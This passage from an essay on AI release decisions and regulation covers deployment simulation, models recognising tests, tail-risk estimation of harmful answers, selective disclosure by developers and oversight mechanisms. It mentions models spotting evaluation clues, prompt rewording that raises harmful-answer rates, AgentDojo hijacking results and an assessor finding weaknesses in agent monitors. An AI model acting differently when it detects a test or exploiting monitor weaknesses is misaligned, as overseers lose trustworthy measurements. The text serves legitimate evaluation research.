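The method's simulated conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, so it would sort an equal mix of the two correctly about 97% of the time. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so by these labels it would sort an equal mix of those correctly at most about 54% of the time. That is below the 59.5% at which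 the lab in the worked example would have to worry. But the 59.5% threshold applies to the best possible guesser, and newer models may notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run commands and contact other services. A lab can't let an untested agent act on live systems, since it might do the harm the lab is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the agent's tools, using records of tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent. A detector based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services.

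Outside researchers don't have a lab's private records, but they can replay public conversations. With 100,000 conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time.

### Using simulation in release decisions

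In the forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers say that the method complements traditional evaluations but doesn't replace them, and that it has already informed deployment decisions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The simulation produced this forecast, but OpenAI still had to decide what rate was acceptable, and it judged the new rate low enough.

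The card also reports a median error of only 1.2 times, but this comes from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The replay shows that the software had become more realistic, but it doesn't test whether users behave differently with a new model. Comparing the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release would have tested this directly, but OpenAI had since changed its method too much for a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize such checks in future.

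OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps in choosing between the two models, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release either one, because that depends on whether its rate of serious misbehaviour is below break-even. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

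### Rare answers to the same question

Even a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

Some failures are rare because a model answers the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models with freely available weights. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when asked each one 10,000 times.

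Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so they used *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They drew answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and corrected for the difference. If the less safe version is 100 times as likely as the real model to give a particular answer, that answer counts for a hundredth as much. The estimates matched those from repeated asking but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

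A tenfold reduction in the number of trials could change some decisions. In the earlier case of a harm that cancels the value of 100,000 sessions, the lab needed about 300,000 clean trials but could run only 100,000. With the reduction, 30,000 might be enough. But the reduction applies only to harms that are rare because the system seldom gives the harmful answer. If a harm is rare because few people ask the question that triggers it, sampling more answers to other questions won't reveal it.

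The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's rate from about one harmful answer in a million to nearly one in five. A lab that measured only the original wording could estimate its rate precisely and still not know how often the model would answer other wordings harmfully.

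To deal with this, Angell and colleagues used their estimates for some questions to forecast the worst case among others. If a share F of questions have a probability of harm below some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Suppose one question in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. Then there is a 99% chance that 5,000 new questions will include at least one such question. Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded requests were accurate for the other 70%. But both sets came from a single collection split at random, so the new questions were certain to resemble the old ones. In real use, the lab has to assume this resemblance (the linking assumption).

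The method also needs a grader that recognises harm and access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually don't have. So far, Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering.

### Borrowing from trials of earlier models

Counting harmful answers doesn't show what happens to the people who receive them. A randomised trial can, but few organisations can afford a new one every time they update a model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a trial of one model to bound the effect of another.

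They consider models that make predictions to help someone else decide, such as a model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Researchers can run the new model on the records of everyone in the old trial and see where its predictions would have differed. To turn this into bounds on outcomes, they make three main assumptions:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
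- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much as a less accurate model's, and its mistakes do at least as much damage.
- When a model makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alarm, people act the same way whichever model made it.

Where none of these assumptions helps, the method uses the best and worst possible outcomes, as in Manski's original bounds.

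Unlike an assumption about untested traffic, these assumptions can be disproved by the trial data. Suppose the trial compared two models. If, in the cases where one was right and the other wrong, people did worse on average with the right one, the assumption about correct predictions is false. But Zhang and colleagues stress that passing this test doesn't prove an assumption true, since it could hold for the models in the trial and fail for the new one.

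They tested the method on a simulation based partly on real data about American judges who saw risk scores before setting bail. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 1. For a new model that raised many more alarms than the trial model, their bounds were 0.331 wide, compared with 0.704 for an earlier method. For a retrained model closer to the trial model, their bounds were 0.121 wide, compared with 0.362 for the earlier method. The true value was inside the bounds each time.

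Narrower bounds settle the decision only if existing practice scores outside them. The retrained model's outcome was between 0.616 and 0.737. If existing practice scored 0.60, a court should adopt the model, but if it scored 0.70, the court still couldn't tell which was better. The other model's bounds, 0.430 to 0.761, contain both scores, so the court couldn't tell in either case.

These results are also not about language models, and the method would be hard to apply to a general assistant. It works best when someone can later establish the correct answer for every person in the trial, which is possible for a diagnosis but not for most open-ended conversations.

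### When people don't follow the answer

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) examine how far a better test could close the gap between testing and use. They separate *task assumptions*, which concern the conversations, from *outcome assumptions*, which concern what people do afterwards. A lab can check task assumptions by collecting realistic conversations, but it has to study people's behaviour or run a trial to check outcome assumptions.

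Their main example is a randomised trial published in 2026 by Bean and colleagues, who asked members of the public to identify medical conditions with the help of a language model. When the models received all the relevant facts in one message written by a doctor, they identified the condition 95% of the time. People using them managed only 34%. Raman and colleagues split up the fall by changing one feature at a time:

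| Test conditions | Success rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions written by doctors | 95% | |
| Questions written by patients, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Questions written by patients, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Real people making the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

About half of the fall, 31 points, concerns the conversations, so better benchmarks could capture it. The other 30 points concern what people did with the answers, which a benchmark that measures only conversations could not capture. Raman and colleagues note that the split between the first two falls depends on the order in which they changed the features. They also present this as one case study whose figures may not apply elsewhere.

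Deployment simulation would help with the first half of this gap, because it starts from messages that real users wrote, but not with the second, because it stops at the model's reply. The gap also affects the estimate of benefit. In the trial, people with a language model did no better than people without one. If that were true of the assistant in the worked example, a session would be worth about 0 instead of 1, and no harm rate would be low enough to justify release.

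Raman and colleagues recommend checking assumptions in stages. Benchmark developers would first publish a standard list of their benchmark's assumptions, and anyone planning to deploy a model would compare the list with their own setting. The deployers would then collect a small number of realistic conversations, test the task assumptions, and fix any large fall in performance. After that, they would rank the outcome assumptions by importance and run behavioural studies or trials for the most important ones that earlier research hasn't settled. This order saves money because a model that fails on realistic conversations never reaches an expensive trial. The lists are so far only a proposal, and nobody has shown that they improve decisions.

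### How much of the range is left

Each method reduces some of the causes of partial identification and leaves others.

| Cause of the range | What reduces it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that are rare | Tail-risk estimation | Questions unlike those in the sample |
| Inputs that the tests leave out | Deployment simulation | Uses that begin only with the new model |
| Models that recognise a test | Deployment simulation | Clues that current detectors miss |
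| Graders that make mistakes | None of these methods | All of it, unless people check samples |
| What people do with the answers | New trials, or bounds from earlier ones | Models very different from any in a trial |

This may be enough to settle the worked example. Suppose the lab replays its old traffic, forecasts a harm rate of 0.001, trusts that forecast to within a factor of five, and assumes the worst about any use unlike anything in its records. It should then deploy if less than about 1.5% of the new assistant's use is of that kind. The lab still has to defend the factor of five and the 1.5%, but it can support both by comparing its forecasts for earlier releases with what happened. It had no such evidence for its original assumption about u.

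The same approach fails for the most serious harms. If the lab assumes the worst about new uses, their share of conversations has to be smaller than the break-even harm rate, which is one in 50 for the assistant but one in 100,000 for the much worse harm considered earlier. No sample of past conversations could show that fewer than one in 100,000 future ones will be of a new kind, especially if the new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. So even with a good simulation, the lab still has to choose under ambiguity for those harms.

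## Who chooses the tests and the assumptions

So far we have taken the developer's bounds as given, but the developer profits from release and usually decides which tests to run, how to score them, which results to publish and which linking assumptions to make. A regulator could apply any of the rules perfectly and still approve the wrong system because the developer had selected the evidence.

Developers have the motive and the opportunity to test and report selectively. Good capability scores help sell a model, and reporting risks can invite lawsuits. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one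 release and released the best.

### Leaving out part of the truth

Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, studies a researcher who can't lie but can choose what to disclose. A policymaker sees the disclosed statistics, free of sampling error, and treats every state of the world that fits them as possible. The policymaker follows the maximin rule, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

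Rosenthal's example has two treatments and two equally large groups of patients, which we can call young and old.

| Treatment | Young who recover | Old who recover | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| New | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

A policymaker who sees all the data chooses the standard treatment. A researcher who prefers the new one can reverse that choice by leaving out how young patients fared on the standard treatment, which conceals the outcomes of only 10% of the patients studied. The new treatment still helps exactly 12.5% of patients, but the standard one could now help anywhere from none to 50%. The policymaker switches to the new treatment because its worst case is now better.

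Rosenthal proves that a researcher can lead a maximin policymaker to choose any option, whatever the truth, if and only if all the options have the same worst case before any data arrive. Treatment problems of this kind meet that condition because any treatment might fail for everyone. The researcher never needs to hide more than one dimension of the data.

Rosenthal shows that a policymaker who suspects that missing results favour the standard treatment may be unable to infer anything from the fact that they are missing. The researcher can pick a disclosure that would have been the same whatever the withheld results were.

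The lab's problem is different because not deploying has a known value of 0. If a system is harmful, truthful disclosure can't remove that possibility from the bounds, so a maximin regulator will never approve it. But the regulator could approve a harmful system when it has to compare a new model with an existing one whose harms are also uncertain.

### Leading a regulator who minimises regret

The first omission would not mislead a policymaker who minimised maximum regret. With the young patients' results missing, the largest regret is 0.125 for the standard treatment and 0.375 for the new one. But the researcher could instead leave out the results for old patients on the new treatment. None of them recovered, but the policymaker doesn't know that, so the new treatment might help anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5% of patients. The largest regret is now 0.375 for the standard treatment and 0.125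 for the new one, so the policymaker switches to the new treatment.

Rosenthal proves that a policymaker who must choose one treatment for everyone can be led to choose any treatment in this way. In the proof, the researcher hides everything. Each treatment might then help everyone while the other helps no one, so both have a largest regret of 1, and Rosenthal assumes that ties are broken in the researcher's favor. A policymaker could prevent this by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance, but that wouldn't help in the example above, where the new treatment wins without a tie.

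The result fails if the policymaker may randomise. Suppose the new treatment helps nobody and the standard one helps everybody. No truthful disclosure can rule this out, so the new treatment's maximum regret is 1 whatever the researcher discloses. A coin toss between the two has an expected regret of at most 0.5, so the researcher can't make the new treatment the best choice.

This protection is only partial. When the old patients' results are missing, a policymaker who can split the population gives the new treatment to 75% of patients, but would give it to none under full disclosure. With two options, such a policymaker never gives everyone the worse one, but may give it to most people.

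The lab in the worked example could use the same trick. Suppose it privately tests the remaining tenth of its traffic and finds that u is 0.25, so v is −0.295 and the lab should hold. All the harm comes from kinds of request that make up 38% of that traffic. The lab publishes its clean results for the other 62%.

| What the lab publishes | Possible u | Regulator who can only approve or reject | Regulator who can split |
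|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 to 1 | Reject | Release to 19.1% |
| Only the clean results | 0 to 0.38 | Approve | Release to 50% |
| Everything | 0.25 | Reject | Release to nobody |

Both regulators minimise maximum regret, and the lab does better with a selective report than with no report or a full one. A regulator could announce in advance that it will count anything left out as harmful. It would then take u to be 0.38, which is above the break-even value of 0.191, and reject the assistant. But this rule also penalises a lab that leaves something out for a good reason, such as to avoid publishing instructions for an attack.

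### Choosing how to score

Even if a developer publishes its results, outsiders may be unable to check what it concluded from them. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection built for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. For each, they tried to reconstruct a past claim from the evidence attached to it, and they succeeded for 14. The other 110 lacked something essential, most often a reliable link to the original evidence or the results of the systems being compared. Some lacked a record of the AI graders' decisions.

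Running the evaluation again wouldn't fill these gaps, because the new results wouldn't show what happened in the original run. A missing record also doesn't make the original claim false. The census covers one frozen version of the collection, and Qin and Tong don't offer it as an estimate for AI evaluations in general.

A separate audit covered AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. The benchmark's documentation supports more than one way to decide which runs count and how to average them.

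| Reading of the same results | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Utility-conditional | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Lower scores are better, so Claude ranks first under both readings, but Gemini and GPT-4o-mini change places. Qin and Tong consider the second reading disputable and leave it out of their main analysis, where the order doesn't change. If a regulator set a pass mark of 25%, Claude would pass under both readings, but the choice of reading would determine which of the other two models passed. How much the scoring matters therefore depends on the decision being made.

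*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety finding. Collecting more results does not remove uncertainty about scoring, so it is another source of partial identification, which the developer can often control.

### Rules for applicants who know more than the regulator

A regulator can also design its rule on the assumption that applicants will try to exploit it. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a company that knows whether its product is good and has to pay for a trial before it can apply. If the trial costs c and approval is worth b to the company, the owner of a bad product will apply only if

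(chance of approval) × b ≥ c.

The regulator can therefore keep bad products away by setting the chance of approving one below c/b.

In Tetenov's model, the owners of harmful systems don't apply, so a maximin regulator can approve systems that pass and still have a worst case of 0. This answers the complaint that such a regulator would never approve anything, for fear that a harmful system had passed by luck. The model also gives a reason for choosing one significance level over another. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the level at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

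The approval standard has to be stricter for very profitable products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make it unprofitable again to run trials on them.

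An AI evaluation may cost very little compared with the profit from a release. Suppose testing an assistant costs $100,000 and approval is worth $10 million, so c/b is 1%. The earlier pass mark of no harms in 150 sessions would let through 4.8% of systems at the break-even harm rate, so a developer could expect to profit from submitting a bad system. To remove that incentive, the regulator would need to require 228 sessions without harm.

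The number of tests also matters. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that an applicant who tests many claims should face a stricter standard for each if the total cost of the research is fixed. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims, the standard need not be stricter. A lab that has already built its testing software can often add another evaluation for almost nothing, so it is closer to the fixed-cost case.

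But these rules deter only applicants whose faults show up in the test. At its harm rate in tested traffic, the assistant would pass a 228-session test about 80% of the time, whether u was 0 or 1. A lab that knew u was 1 would pay $100,000 for an 80% chance at $10 million. Raising the fee to $8 million would deter that lab, but it would equally deter one with a safe assistant.

### Recommendations that come with a guarantee

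In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) ask what a decision-maker should demand from an analyst whose work they can't check in detail. The analyst recommends an action and gives a *certificate*, an upper limit on the loss from that action. The method that produces the certificate must give a correct limit at least 95% of the time, whatever the true state of the world. The decision-maker follows the recommendation only if the certificate is no higher than the known loss from a safe default.

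If losses range from 0 to 1 and the default has a loss of C, this rule has an expected loss of at most C + 0.05 × (1 − C). The decision-maker can do worse than the default only when the certificate is wrong. That happens at most 5% of the time, and the extra loss is then at most 1 − C.

In the worked example, we can set the loss at 0 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst. The loss from deploying is then u, and the loss from holding is 0.191. A regulator would approve the assistant only with a certificate that u is at most 0.191. The expected net benefit could then not fall below −0.2 per session, compared with −4.045 if the regulator approved without a certificate.

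As long as the certificates are valid, the analyst doesn't have to share the regulator's goals or even be very skilled, which is attractive when the analyst works for the developer. But validity depends on the assumptions behind the certificate. If the lab assumes nothing about the untested traffic, a valid method must give a limit of 1 at least 95% of the time, because u could be 1, and the regulator would nearly always hold. A lab that assumes u is at most ten times the tested rate can produce a certificate far below 0.191, but the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption.

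Someone also has to decide whether the certificate limits loss or regret. When an estimate of net benefit has normally distributed errors, a certificate that limits loss leads to the usual 5% test, which approves a system only if the estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero. Andrews and Chen show that a certificate that limits regret, with a standard confidence interval, leads the regulator to approve a system whenever the estimate is positive.

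In a footnote, Andrews and Chen suggest that analysts could back their certificates by selling insurance that pays out if the loss exceeds the stated limit. This would help with untested traffic, because the payment would depend on what happened in use. A lab that knew u was 1 would lose money by insuring a limit of 0.191. The arrangement works only if someone measures the harm after release and the lab can afford to pay for it, so it can't cover the worst catastrophes.

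### Registering tests in advance

Medicine and economics have tried to limit selective reporting by making researchers commit to their methods before they see results. US law requires many clinical trials to register their outcome measures within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Selective reporting also occurs in fields without such rules. Rosenthal cites a 2021 study by Lenz and Sahn, who found that over 30% of the observational studies they sampled from a leading political science journal reached statistical significance only after the researchers added control variables, an effect the researchers didn't disclose or justify.

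*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes registration as almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Kaur proposes that labs register the kinds of harm they will test for, the rates they aim to detect, how they will sample prompts and what results would lead to release.

Registration would do most to stop a lab from repeating a test until it passes. A system at the break-even harm rate will rarely pass the 150-session test on one try, but if the lab can run the test 27 times and report the best result, the chance of a pass is about 74%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a strict remedy for a related problem, checking whether AI research agents have made real discoveries. Under its proposal, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. This removes the benefit of quietly starting again, but an audit stopped by an honest software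 failure also uses up part of the allowance.

A public plan may also reveal dangerous methods or help a developer train its model for the test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that national AI safety institutes keep registrations in a secure archive and review the methods before testing begins. Another option, included in the reporting checklist of *Evaluation Cards* (2026), is to publish a short code computed from a private plan. If anyone altered the plan, the code would no longer match it.

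The biggest drawback of registering tests in advance may be lost flexibility. A red team often learns what to look for only after it has started, and Anthropic gave up specifying its tests in advance for a similar reason. A lab could register a basic set of tests and report later ones separately. But registration can't make a test relevant. The lab in the worked example could register its whole testing programme, follow it exactly and still learn nothing about u.

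### Outside evaluators

Kaur argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods cannot resolve. But an outsider who can only send prompts to a finished model may miss much of what the developer knows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually inside the developer's offices. The proposal is mainly about how labs use AI internally, but the same access could help evaluators check the evidence for a release.

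The first two assessments of this kind were useful but small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments.

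Evaluators on site may see trade secrets or discover things that expose the developer to lawsuits. They also take up staff time that could otherwise go to safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and agreeing contracts in advance. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

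These terms matter because an evaluator who depends on the developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including the developer's published safety framework, so it may not examine the developer's choice of tests.

Publishing more about test design would let outsiders object to it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that disclosure would make strategic test design easier to challenge but would not end it, and calls transparency a weak tool on its own. It proposes that companies disclose how they built and checked their tests, but not necessarily the questions still in use.

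### Reporting how far an assumption can bend

A lab can also report how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Andrews and Chen do this for a programme that helped low-income families in Seattle move to neighbourhoods where children tend to do better later in life. Two research teams had reached very different conclusions about the evidence for the recommended neighbourhoods, partly because they made different assumptions about where families would move.

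Andrews and Chen varied that assumption. If families start out where voucher holders actually lived, the data are enough to certify a benefit even when families choose the worst recommended neighbourhoods, provided they spread across at least 45% of them. If families might also be leaving the best of the other neighbourhoods, the threshold rises to 80%. In the experiment they spread across about 35%, so the data aren't enough to certify a benefit under either assumption. Readers can use these figures without accepting anyone's preferred assumption.

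Yang and Chen apply the same idea to AI leaderboards. For each claim that one model beats another, they calculate how many private variants the developer could have tested before the claim lost its statistical support. That number depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, because near-identical variants offer few extra chances of a lucky score. In their audit of 394 claims about neighbouring models on one leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even if the developer had tested no private variants.

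The weakness is that outsiders can't observe how similar the private variants were. Even with the data, that similarity is easy to mismeasure. For one family of models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they used the score that determined the ranking.

For the assistant, the report would give the break-even value of 0.191 as the limit on u. The limit is this high only because the report assumes that 10% of traffic is untested. If the true share were 20%, the limit would be 0.096, and if it were 50%, the limit would be 0.039. A developer could make its case look robust by varying only the assumption that can change the most before the decision does. A better report would vary both, though with many assumptions this soon becomes hard to read. Someone still has to judge whether u could plausibly exceed the limit.

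### The case for letting developers choose

Developers know where their systems tend to fail and how people use them. A regulator that imposed one standard test on every developer would waste some of that knowledge, and the test might target outdated problems.

Bates and colleagues argue formally for letting applicants choose the test. In their model, the regulator requires only that an applicant with a bad product can't expect to earn more from approval than it spent on the trial. The applicant may propose any test that meets this requirement. Only applicants with good products have a reason to apply, and each picks the test most likely to show that its product is good. If the public benefit of a good product grows in proportion to the profit that the regulator allows, the applicant's choice is also best for the regulator.

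The argument depends on whether the regulator can check how often a bad system would pass the proposed test. The regulator can check this for harms in tested traffic. For harms outside that traffic, the pass rate depends on the linking assumption, so a developer that chose both the test and the assumption could formally meet the condition with a system it knew to be dangerous.

I would therefore let developers design the tests but not decide how to treat untested traffic. The regulator could announce beforehand that such traffic counts as harmful unless outside evaluators with access to the usage records accept a lower ceiling. The lab in the worked example could then release the assistant by cutting untested traffic below about 1.9% of use, or by persuading the evaluators that u is below 0.191. Neither may be possible for the most severe harms, and the rule would then block release, even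 of some safe systems.
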